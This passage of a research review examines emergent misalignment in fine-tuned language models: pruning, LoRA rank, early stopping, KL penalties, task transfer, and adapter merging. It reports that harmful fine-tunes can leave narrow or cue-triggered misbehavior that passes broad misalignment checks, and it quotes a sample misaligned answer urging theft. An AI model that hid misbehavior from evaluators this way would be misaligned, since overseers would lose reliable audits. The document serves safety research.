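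The choice of directions is a better explanation. All of Nadaf's edits to finished models translated the persona directions from activations to weights in the same simple way, by finding the parts of the writing matrices that output directly along them. He reports that the resulting weight directions overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. A more suitable edit, which Nadaf did not build, would start from the gradient of a misalignment measure with respect to every weight, which accounts for the intervening layers. His results therefore count against one way of choosing what to remove, but another might work.

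### Blocking a shared write subspace

Nadaf also constructed a subspace from the weights. He took eight directions that the updates of the published organisms had in common and called them the shared write core. A fine-tune's update is roughly a hundred times as concentrated in these directions as in random ones.

A step within the core also tends to change behavioral loss much more than an equally long step in a random subspace. Nadaf measured how sharply the loss curves along each direction and found that the total curvature over the core was 6.92 times that of a random subspace of the same dimension. However, he selected the core directions because harmful fine-tunes had moved along them, and he did not build a comparison core from benign fine-tunes, so the high curvature could be a property of the directions that any fine-tune uses.

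He then fine-tuned on bad data while preventing the update from entering the core. The constraint worked as intended, since the share of the update inside the core fell to about the chance level. The effect on behavior was modest:

| Measure | Effect of blocking the core | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the broad misalignment margin | −0.541 | −0.149 (random subspace blocked) |
| Answers judged misaligned | 20.9% | 22.6% (ordinary fine-tuning) |
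| Margin for depicting a bad character on request | 3.50 | 9.31 (ordinary fine-tuning), 9.56 (random subspace blocked) |

When Nadaf treated groups of related prompts as the unit of analysis, as he does elsewhere, the broad margin fell by 0.647, which is of borderline significance (p = 0.052). Each judged rate comes from about 700 answers, so sampling error could easily produce a gap of 1.7 points. The loss of the ability to portray a bad character is much clearer. That ability is useful for writing fiction, and its loss may mean that the core carries the general skill of writing in a character's voice, with misalignment as one use of it. Nadaf tested only one strength of the constraint, and he did not try removing the core from a finished model.

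### Pruning weights before fine-tuning

The best evidence that misalignment depends on a removable part of the weights comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The researchers selected individual weights and set them to zero in the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice.

Their method scores each weight W by

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over a set of example answers, where L is the negative log-probability of an answer. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so L changes by approximately −I(W). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and removing it would raise L by about 0.1, making the answer less probable. Strongly negative scores therefore mark weights that support the answer. A large weight with no gradient scores zero, so the method selects weights by their estimated effect.

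Some of the weights that support misaligned answers also support ordinary ones. To protect these weights, the researchers score every weight again on general instructions with benign answers. This time they ignore the sign of the score, because a weight with a strong effect in either direction may be important. They prune the weights that rank in the top fraction q on the misaligned answers, except for those that also rank in the top fraction p on the benign answers.

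They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, using the standard medical, financial and sports datasets. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 5,000 of the 6,000 examples in one dataset.
2. Have the fine-tuned model answer the other 1,000 prompts, and use its answers to score the weights.
3. Set the selected weights to zero in the original model.
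4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the 5,000 examples and test it on open-ended questions.

For the 14B model, q was 0.001% or 0.002%, depending on the dataset, so pruning removed at most about 300,000 of its 14 billion weights.

Pruned models showed less broad misalignment after fine-tuning, counting only answers outside the training domain. In one example, a user said they had had enough of their husband. The ordinary 14B model, trained on bad medical advice, advised stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy. As a control, the researchers pruned random weights, matching the number of weights removed from each matrix and the distribution of their sizes. This did not reduce misalignment, so the result depends on which weights they removed.

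The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. A judge rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the answers showed the behavior in the training data, such as giving bad medical advice. The test used the 1,000 prompts that had guided the pruning, where any damage should have been greatest. Pruned and unpruned models both scored high after fine-tuning, with nearly equal scores, while models without fine-tuning scored 0.54 or less. Nadaf's activation ablation had eliminated both the narrow behavior and the broader misbehavior, but the pruned models kept giving bad advice in their training field and misbehaved less elsewhere.

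In most cases, weights selected with one dataset also reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on another. The selected sets overlapped more with one another than with a set chosen for answering trivia questions. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights two sets share by the number that appear in either set. The pattern held in all three models.

The transfer results are a fairer test of the method than the same-domain results. The researchers chose p and q to give the lowest misalignment after fine-tuning on the same dataset, while allowing trivia accuracy to fall by up to 10%, so some of the same-domain improvement may come from that selection. In some cases, pruning also harmed other abilities. For example, removing the weights selected with the sports data significantly reduced the 14B model's performance on coding tasks.

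Random weights are again a lenient control, since they matter less to the model's answers. In a stricter comparison, pruning weights that the same method had identified as supporting answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so removing just any important weights is not enough. But the controls did not include weights selected using *good* advice in the same field, and some of the effective weights may support giving advice in general.

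### Reconciling the results

The failure to find a safety subspace is compatible with the success of pruning, because projection removes an output direction for every input to a matrix, while pruning can remove the connection from one input to one output. Suppose mathematics and misalignment use the same output feature of a matrix, but mathematics reaches it from input 1 and misalignment from input 2. Projecting out that feature would damage both, while setting the weight from input 2 to zero would damage only misalignment. No one has shown that the models work this way.

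The methods also differ in how they choose what to remove. Pruning selects weights by their gradients, whereas the projections used directions with large weight changes or directions carried over from activations. Without a comparison that selects directions by their gradients too, we can't tell whether pruning works because it removes individual weights or because it chooses them by their effect. The two lines of work also target different behaviors. If pruning the weights behind harmful compliance rarely prevents emergent misalignment, then failing to isolate harmful compliance is weak evidence about whether emergent misalignment can be isolated.

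Timing probably contributes as well. Pruning before fine-tuning changes the starting model and may remove connections that would have made broad misalignment easy to learn. After ordinary training, many other weights have adapted, so removing the same connections might have less effect. Activation ablation fits this pattern, since it worked much better during training than afterwards.

However, intervening early isn't enough on its own. Nadaf's gradient filter operated throughout training and had no effect, and steering during training backfired for Drake and Eberstadt. Pruning the same selected weights from a finished organism would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of the choice of weights.

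It is also unclear how long the benefit of pruning lasts. The fine-tuning recipe comes from Turner and colleagues, whose standard model organisms use LoRA. A LoRA adapter changes the whole weight matrix, including positions that pruning has set to zero, so further training could rebuild what the researchers removed. Nadaf cites a related case in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

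The pruning researchers say their evidence shows that the selected weights are necessary for misalignment but not sufficient. A model that keeps only these weights stops working, so they cannot be the whole mechanism. However, lower misalignment after pruning shows only that the weights contribute to it. They would be strictly necessary only if misalignment could not form without them. Nadaf's gradient experiments give reason for caution because fine-tuning produced misalignment both when it could write only along the persona directions and when it could not write along them at all.

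Pruning partly isolates a mechanism in the original model that several harmful fine-tunes use. Pruning the medical weights also worked against financial and sports fine-tunes, which is evidence that narrow training in these fields relies on a common mechanism. This does not show that any one of the updates is contained, because a medical update to an unpruned model can still use that mechanism to affect answers on other subjects. Pruning first can make the same training data produce a narrower change in behavior, but the narrowing depends on the model that receives the update, so an auditor could not detect it from the update alone.

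## When narrow training stays narrow

Pruning a model before harmful fine-tuning made the effects of that fine-tuning narrower. In other experiments, harmful fine-tuning had little effect outside its own field even though researchers had not altered the model first. These experiments are the best evidence that containment can happen, and they show that it depends on the fine-tuning method, the data, the model and the length of training.

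### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code, either with rank-32 LoRA adapters or by updating every weight. Both methods used the same examples, prompt template, batch size and number of steps. Over four training runs each, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models. For models trained on secure code, the rate was 0.1% to 0.2% with either method. The gap also appeared when training started from the raw pre-trained model (1.8% with LoRA and 0.1% with full fine-tuning).

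Full fine-tuning was also more consistent, never producing more than 0.75% misaligned answers in any of five runs. LoRA misaligned the model in four of five runs, and in the fifth the rate of misaligned answers was no higher than after training on secure code.

One reason to doubt the gap is that models trained on code often answer ordinary questions in code, which Drake and Eberstadt's scoring does not count as misaligned. Full fine-tuning makes these code answers more common. But in the fully fine-tuned model that wrote the most prose, only 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 6.6% for a rank-32 adapter. In a single run on the Coder version of the model, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose to about 90%, and misalignment stayed below 2%. Answering in code therefore explains only part of the gap.

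Containment also requires that the model learned the narrow behavior, and the evidence for this is less clear. The fully fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 3.1% of the time at step 11, 13.9% by step 67 and about 11% at the end of training. The change is clearer in the average security score of its code, which fell from 77 early in training to the low 30s, while the secure-code model's score stayed higher. The fully fine-tuned model had become worse at writing safe code without becoming hostile in conversation.

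### The rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt then trained adapters of four different ranks on the insecure code, one run for each:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell as the adapters got larger, while the narrow behavior rose unevenly. The rank-1 adapter had hardly learned to write insecure code but was the most misaligned in conversation, so a smaller weight change was not safer.

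It is hard to attribute the lower misalignment of higher-rank adapters to rank alone. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so the larger adapters had also learned the data better. When the researchers varied the learning rate, rank 1 remained more misaligned than rank 64 wherever both had learned the task, but at the lowest rate the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. They attribute the pattern across ranks to a "dose" that combines rank with how far training has gone. That doesn't explain full fine-tuning, which ended with a higher training loss than LoRA and still produced almost no broad misalignment.

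The length of the update doesn't explain it either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the original weights, which shortens the update. As they strengthened the penalty, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%.

### What the weights revealed

In this case, the geometry of the weights did differ between the fine-tunes that spread and those that didn't. Take an update ΔW to a matrix that writes to a residual stream of width d, and a misalignment direction p̂ of length 1. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far the update concentrates on that direction:

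concentration = d · ‖p̂ᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

A random direction gives 1 on average. Over four runs, the results for the instruction-tuned model were:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Secure code | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Only the combination that produced broad misalignment stands out for its component along the misalignment direction, and even that component is tiny. With d = 5,120, a concentration of 3.7 means that about 0.07% of the update's squared size lies along that direction. An auditor who looked only at the update's largest directions could easily miss it.

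This is better evidence than a low cosine between two fine-tunes, because it compares the update with a direction linked to behavior and includes a matched control. But the researchers computed that direction from the answers of LoRA models that were already misaligned, so an auditor would need to have seen the misbehavior before making the measurement.

It is also unclear how far the result depends on that choice of direction. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted the same pattern along the persona vector they built from the untouched model, but it did not appear. Adding that vector to a model's activations causes misalignment, yet the concentration on it was between 1.0 and 1.5 for every fine-tune, including the misaligned ones. A low concentration on one plausible direction therefore can't establish containment.

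### Why medical advice spread anyway

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, contained the effect of insecure code but not that of bad medical advice. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the same 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 25% after LoRA. After training on good medical advice, the rate was 1% or less with either method.

Since only the medical answers are openly harmful, more explicit harm might spread further. Drake and Eberstadt tested the idea by having the harm in four datasets rated independently of the fine-tuned models:

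| Training data, full fine-tuning | Rated explicitness of harm | Broad misalignment | Size of the loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Explicitness doesn't explain how broadly the misalignment spread, since the most explicit dataset caused less broad misalignment than two of the others. The loss slope, shown in the last column, explains it better. To measure it, the researchers add a small amount of the misalignment direction to the finished model's activations while it processes its training answers, and track how quickly the training loss changes. A large slope means the direction still matters for fitting the data. The slopes put the four datasets in the same order as their rates of broad misalignment. With only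 four datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 24, and each rate comes from a single run per starting model.

In Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, whether narrow training causes broad misalignment depends on the capacity of the fine-tuning method and the distance between the training data and the misaligned persona. Insecure code is far from the persona, but a model can lower its training loss somewhat by becoming more like a malicious author. Training a small adapter produces this change because the adapter has little capacity to learn the task any other way. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding directly, so the change isn't needed. Bad medical advice is much closer to the persona, so training on it causes broad misalignment whatever the method.

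Loss slopes at the start of training partly support this. In the original model, moving along the misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code (a slope of −0.52), while moving in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope had almost vanished, as expected if the shortcut is no longer needed. However, the starting slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep, and LoRA training on secure code did not misalign the model, so the existence of a shortcut can't fully explain why training leads to misalignment.

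The distance in this account is mostly a metaphor for now. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of it barely separated medical advice from code, and they rely on the loss slopes instead. Those slopes come from models that have already been trained, so a developer could not use them to predict whether misbehavior from a planned fine-tune would spread.

The explanation also rests on one model family. Nobody has tested the contrast between the two methods outside the general Qwen2.5-32B models, apart from a single comparison on the Coder version. Other model families may behave differently. Gemma-2-27B, trained with LoRA, the method that spread misalignment in Qwen, learned to write insecure code about 21% of the time, roughly twice the comparison rate. Its misbehavior was still contained, or nearly so, with broad misalignment of only 1.7% against 0.5% (p = 0.055).

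### How often insecure code spreads

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for broad misalignment across a much wider range of models. They used rank-32 LoRA to train 12 open models from four families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, separately on insecure code and on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

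Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs. Three others met it in one of the two runs. The effects of training on insecure code therefore stay narrow in many models, at least by this test.

But the test could miss an effect as small as the one in Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA models. If 3.3% of a model's completions dropped from a score of 9 to 1, its average score would fall by about 0.26. Schreiber and Goldstein found gaps of 0.22 to 0.29 in three of the smaller models, and none was statistically significant. A result of "no significant misalignment" in this study could therefore come from a model that answers maliciously a few times in every hundred.

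The result is also specific to code. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them scored worse on the same sentences. Some of those sentences concern human safety, so the drop may partly reflect the narrow behavior itself. Seven of the 12 models also got worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods.

### Longer training

When training on insecure code did cause broader misalignment, it usually did so late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during its roughly 40 training steps. They found the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart, and measured how much of the insecure coding skill it had learned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this version had at least 90% of the final skill, and in the other two it had 75% and 87%. In one run,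 DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8, when its alignment was still close to normal, and became badly misaligned afterwards.

Stopping these runs early would have kept most of the narrow behavior without the measured broad effect. GPT-4o's developer does not release intermediate versions, but lowering the learning rate gave a similar result. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of the skill, and the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

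These figures make the safe versions look somewhat better than they are, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose each one using the same benchmark on which they called it safe. Misalignment may also appear in sampled answers later than it develops in the model. In Nadaf's runs on insecure code, nearly all of the rise in the misalignment margin came within the first 20 of 375 steps, but most sampled answers remained aligned throughout.

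A follow-up test supports this concern. When instructed to be malicious or evil, or to write insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping contained the misbehavior under ordinary prompts, but the training still made it easier to bring out.

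Early stopping barely helped when models were trained on bad medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the improvement in training loss, and no run reached 90% without becoming misaligned. Early stopping works when a model learns the task before it generalizes to broader misbehavior, but these models apparently did both at the same time.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar result for advice data. In most of its experiments, broad misalignment increased as training loss fell. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping one would produce a narrower solution. No schedule produced a model that fit the training data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned on other questions.

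In the rank ladder, by contrast, the adapters with lower training loss were less misaligned. The two results can both be right, because the first compares different moments or schedules of the same kind of training, while the rank ladder compares adapters of different capacity, on different data. Together they mean that a developer can't tell from training loss alone whether a fine-tune has stayed narrow.

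### Holding a model to the narrow solution

Narrow solutions do exist for medical advice, although ordinary training doesn't find them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to minimize

loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL(original, fine-tuned),

where the KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones on prompts about *other* fields, such as finance. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Without the penalty, the rates were about 60% and 40%.

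This is the clearest demonstration that a model can represent the bad behavior in one field separately. The researchers then compared the narrow solution with the general one, and it did worse in three ways:

1. It fit the medical training data less well, even though its update was usually longer.
2. It was more fragile. When they mixed random noise into the adapters, the loss on the training data rose faster for the narrow solution.
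3. It did not last. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned.

Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model predicts bad *medical* advice better than a narrowly misaligned one. One hypothesis is that the narrow model must also identify which questions are medical, and rare mistakes can add a lot to cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, while the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions but fails to recognize the other 5% as medical and gives it 0.001. The narrow model's average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.83, which is higher than the general model's −ln 0.5 = 0.69, even though the narrow model does better on 95% of the questions.

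The general solution needed a smaller weight update than the narrow one, so someone inspecting the weights can't infer from a small update that the misbehavior is contained. Behavioral tests can also miss the problem. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up their weight updates. Those updates already contained the general solution, but too weakly to show up in the answers.

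The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts it covers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied a KL penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves, which requires no extra data. It prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that called for unfamiliar answers. A penalty on the training prompts limits everything the model would learn from the data. Applying it to other prompts instead limits only spillover, but the developer has to choose those prompts in advance.

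Mixing in good examples from other subjects is a simpler way to provide the same information, and the results are mixed. Soligo and colleagues still got broad misalignment when only a sixth of their data was bad medical advice. They eliminated it by diluting the advice one part in twelve, but then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues did better by choosing the added examples carefully. They scored each candidate answer by

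(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, L_aligned is its loss under the original model, and ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be particularly unlikely to give. After the researchers removed refusals, which had made the models less coherent, this method gave the best overall results. It prevented broad misalignment while letting the models learn both harmless tasks and the narrow harmful one. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset being defended, so the method doesn't require knowing the exact fine-tune in advance.

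### Transfer follows the task more than the topic

All these experiments define the training domain by subject, such as medicine or code, which may be the wrong boundary. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from the task it asks the model to do. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 datasets, each with harmful answers and matching good ones. They fine-tuned a separate model on the harmful answers in each dataset, then tested each model on all 12 datasets.

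In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model trained on one subject was often about as misaligned on the other two. The task made a larger difference than the subject, and misalignment was typically highest when a model was tested on the task it was trained on. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring questions than models trained on harmful critiques. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. Results from a Llama and an OLMo model also supported the conclusion that the task matters more than the subject.

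Some tasks leave less room for harm. For example, it is difficult to summarize a passage maliciously and still make sense. Askin and colleagues confirmed that models gave more harmful answers to prompts that left more room for them. This difference between prompts can't explain the tutoring comparison, because both groups of models answered the same tutoring questions.

They also checked the pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the exact similarity between subjects and between tasks. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled one "misaligned". They trained a small transformer to prefer the other kind for all subjects and tasks, then fine-tuned it on the "misaligned" kind for one subject and one task. The new preference carried over to distant subjects when the task stayed the same, but weakened sharply when the task changed. Nothing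 in this language is harmful, so the experiment shows only how a learned preference generalizes.

Li and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the format of training data but kept its content. They turned bad medical advice into programming requests in which a function returns the advice, and they turned insecure code into conversational advice about code. Training on the code format produced about half as much broad misalignment on average as training on the advice format. The usual test questions are conversational, like the advice format, so the apparent containment of insecure code may come partly from a mismatch between the training and test formats.

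A claim that misbehavior is contained should specify which subjects and which tasks were tested. A model trained to give bad medical advice might summarize medical papers normally but still give dangerous financial advice. An auditor who varies only the subject, or only the task, could misjudge how far the misbehavior spreads.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

Several studies find that harmful fine-tuning spreads more in larger models, although it should spread less if larger models compartmentalized their learning more. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, misalignment from insecure code increased with the number of parameters (r = 0.67 over 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated size), and the correlation was 0.90 for medical advice. The only open models misaligned in both runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Those few very large models drive the correlation for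 code, so it may reflect a size threshold or something else they share.

Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment increased with model size within the Qwen family. When trained on insecure code with a rank-1 adapter, the 32B model was misaligned 10.4% of the time, while the 7B and 14B models never went much above 2% with an adapter of any rank. They cite earlier work by Turner and colleagues in which misalignment grew with size in Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma.

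Domingues and colleagues tested eight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much it changed. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.24 over 13 datasets and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.20. The highest average was 0.57, for a model with 14 billion parameters, although some of that may reflect lost ability, since the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. None of their models was as large as the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned, so the studies don't contradict each other.

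The most complete case of containment in the same benchmark was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 0.001 and showed almost no change in any of the eight kinds of misbehavior. Its adapters had converged and were active during the test, so a failed training run is unlikely to explain the result. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture may be the reason. In 48 of its 64 layers, a different mechanism replaces ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify that mechanism. If they are right, the containment came from a mismatch between the adapter and the model, and it might not persist with an adapter that also modified the other mechanism.

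Model size has no settled effect on how far misalignment spreads, and in some studies larger models are more susceptible. Yet studies of merging found that fine-tunes of larger models combine more easily. Both trends can hold because they concern different prompts. Merging studies usually test whether each skill survives on its own task, while studies of emergent misalignment measure changes in answers that no fine-tune was supposed to affect. No study has measured both in the same set of models, so the two may still be related. But easy merging can't replace a test of containment, because some of the worst cases of spread occurred in the largest models, where merging tends to be easiest.

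## Merging and mitigation can hide misbehavior without removing it

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether misbehavior survives merging. They merged the medical and financial model organisms for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with each other and with harmless adapters, and did the same with a similar pair for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Merging two misaligned adapters

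Let ΔW₁ be the update of a harmful adapter and ΔW₂ the update of its partner. The merged update is

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂,

which is task arithmetic with coefficients that sum to 1. At a mixing weight λ of 0 the harmful adapter is unchanged, and at 1 the partner has replaced it. Zhou and Rodolà first rescale the partner to the length of the harmful update in every matrix, so that a given λ means the same amount of dilution for any partner.

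The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remains after merging. If a harmful adapter is merged with a harmless one, 100% is the harmful adapter's undiluted rate. If it is merged with another harmful adapter, 100% is the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates.

| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, second harmful adapter | 89% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
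| Qwen, harmless adapter | 78% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, second harmful adapter | 92% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, harmless adapter | 77% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Across all the mixing weights they tried, up to 0.6, the pairs of harmful adapters kept 83–96%.

In the equal mix, both Qwen merges contain the medical update at half strength. Almost no broad misalignment remains when the other half is a harmless adapter, but nearly all of it remains when the other half is the financial update, even though the medical and financial adapters were trained on different subjects. The two updates probably act on a partly shared mechanism that responds steeply to how strongly it is pushed, as in Nadaf's steering experiment.

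The two adapters may not contribute equally, because the financial one loses less of its effect when diluted. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed the Qwen organisms with random updates at λ = 0.25, the financial one kept 87% of its broad misalignment and the medical one kept 38%. The coefficients also sum to 1, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer adds two harmful adapters at full strength.

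### Broad misalignment fades first

Zhou and Rodolà also measured how much narrow misbehavior remained as they diluted each organism with a harmless adapter. They tested broad misalignment with the usual eight open-ended questions, and narrow misbehavior with the same questions moved into a medical or financial setting. At a mixing weight of λ = 0.4, the medical Qwen organism kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its narrow misbehavior. Across four organisms and seven mixing weights, the narrow behavior survived significantly better than the broad behavior in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never occurred. The pattern also held in the Llama organisms with two other harmless adapters, and no choice of cutoffs for the judge's scores reversed it.

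A model can therefore pass a check for broad misalignment while still showing the harm it was trained to produce. Suppose an organism gives harmful answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. If a merge keeps 10% of the first rate and 37% of the second, the rates fall to 4% and 22%. Some models trained on harmless data score above 4% on the usual general questions, so a tester might find nothing unusual. The merge has technically brought the misbehavior closer to containment, but a developer who relies on broad misalignment to detect a bad fine-tune could miss the medical harm that remains.

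The formula multiplies the whole harmful update by one factor, so it can't explain why the two behaviors fade at different rates. Zhou and Rodolà argue that the adapter stores the narrow behavior more redundantly. When they kept a random 60% of the update's entries and deleted the rest, about 30% of the narrow behavior survived in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10% of its original rate. But random deletion without rescaling also weakens the update as a whole, so this may be another case of dilution. A simpler explanation is that medical questions need a smaller harmful update than general ones to produce a harmful answer, so any weakening would stop the harmful answers to general questions first. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that prompts close to the training data produce the most harmful answers.

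How much of the misbehavior survives depends heavily on which entries are kept. In Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow misbehavior, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Merging rules designed to reduce interference between updates preserved less of both than plain averaging did. In Qwen at λ = 0.1, one such rule, TIES, kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow misbehavior, while averaging kept 85% of each.

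Merging can also remove both broad and narrow misbehavior. When Zhou and Rodolà skipped the rescaling, mixing in 10% of an adapter trained for retrieval eliminated both. The outcome therefore depends on which adapter is merged in and on its size, so a developer has to test for the narrow harm directly.

### Joint training can produce what no merge contains

Both misaligned organisms had the broad behavior before merging. To study an ability that the parts largely lack, Zhou and Rodolà used activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activations. They tested one oracle trained on a classification task, one trained on questions about system prompts (the instructions a developer places before a conversation), and one trained on both. Each oracle had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained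 on.

On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, and neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6% across all the weights and merging rules the researchers tried. The two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, so there was little reason to expect them to interfere.

Zhou and Rodolà then calculated how much of the joint update a weighted merge could reproduce at best, by choosing α and β to minimize

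‖ΔW_joint − αΔW₁ − βΔW₂‖².

The best choice of coefficients captured 37% of the joint update's squared length, and using separate coefficients for every module raised this only to 40%. The rest of the update had 0% accuracy on its own. Gradually adding it to the best reconstruction raised accuracy almost linearly, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

The 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even LoRA adapters trained on identical data can be nearly orthogonal. A joint update could therefore lie mostly outside what merging can reach without having learned anything new. The accuracy figures, however, do show that the merges lack the ability. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill but only 53% of its ability to find secret words, so the merges weren't simply broken.

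Nadaf's experiments with bad data from medicine, finance, sports and code allow a similar comparison for misbehavior rather than for finding secret words. They compare a model trained on all four fields together with the sum of four single-field adapters, using the same amount of data per field. The table shows how much each model's average log-probabilities rose above the original model's on questions unrelated to the training data.

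| Log-probability of | Trained together | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | +128.2 | +115.6 |
| Aligned answers | +83.9 | +62.1 |
| Margin (misaligned minus aligned) | +44.3 | +53.5 |

Joint training did more harm than merging when measured by the misaligned answers alone (by 12.6), but less when measured by the margin between misaligned and aligned answers (by 9.2). The sign reverses because joint training also raised the aligned answers by more than merging did.

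Nadaf chose the first readout before the experiment, but neither readout is clearly the right one. Fine-tuning can make every answer of a certain style more probable, which inflates the first readout. The margin corrects for this, but its interpretation depends on why the aligned answers rose, which Nadaf could not explain. The sampled answers also leave it unclear how much the number of fields matters. The jointly trained model's rate of 26.9% was not reliably above the single-field average of 15.4%, and a model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%.

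Still, the jointly trained model differed from the merged one on both readouts, in opposite directions. Testing the four adapters separately or summed would not have shown how a model trained on all the data would behave.

### Diluting bad data and training on good data afterwards

Developers mix datasets more often than they mix adapters, and bad training examples usually come mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good data removes emergent misalignment or just makes it conditional, so that misaligned answers appear only when the prompt contains a cue related to the training data.

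In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They then asked the models the usual eight questions, both without a system prompt and with a system prompt to answer in a code-like format.

| Share of insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
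| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so a small amount of good data was enough to make the models look aligned. With the cue, even a large amount of good data did little to reduce misalignment in GPT-4o.

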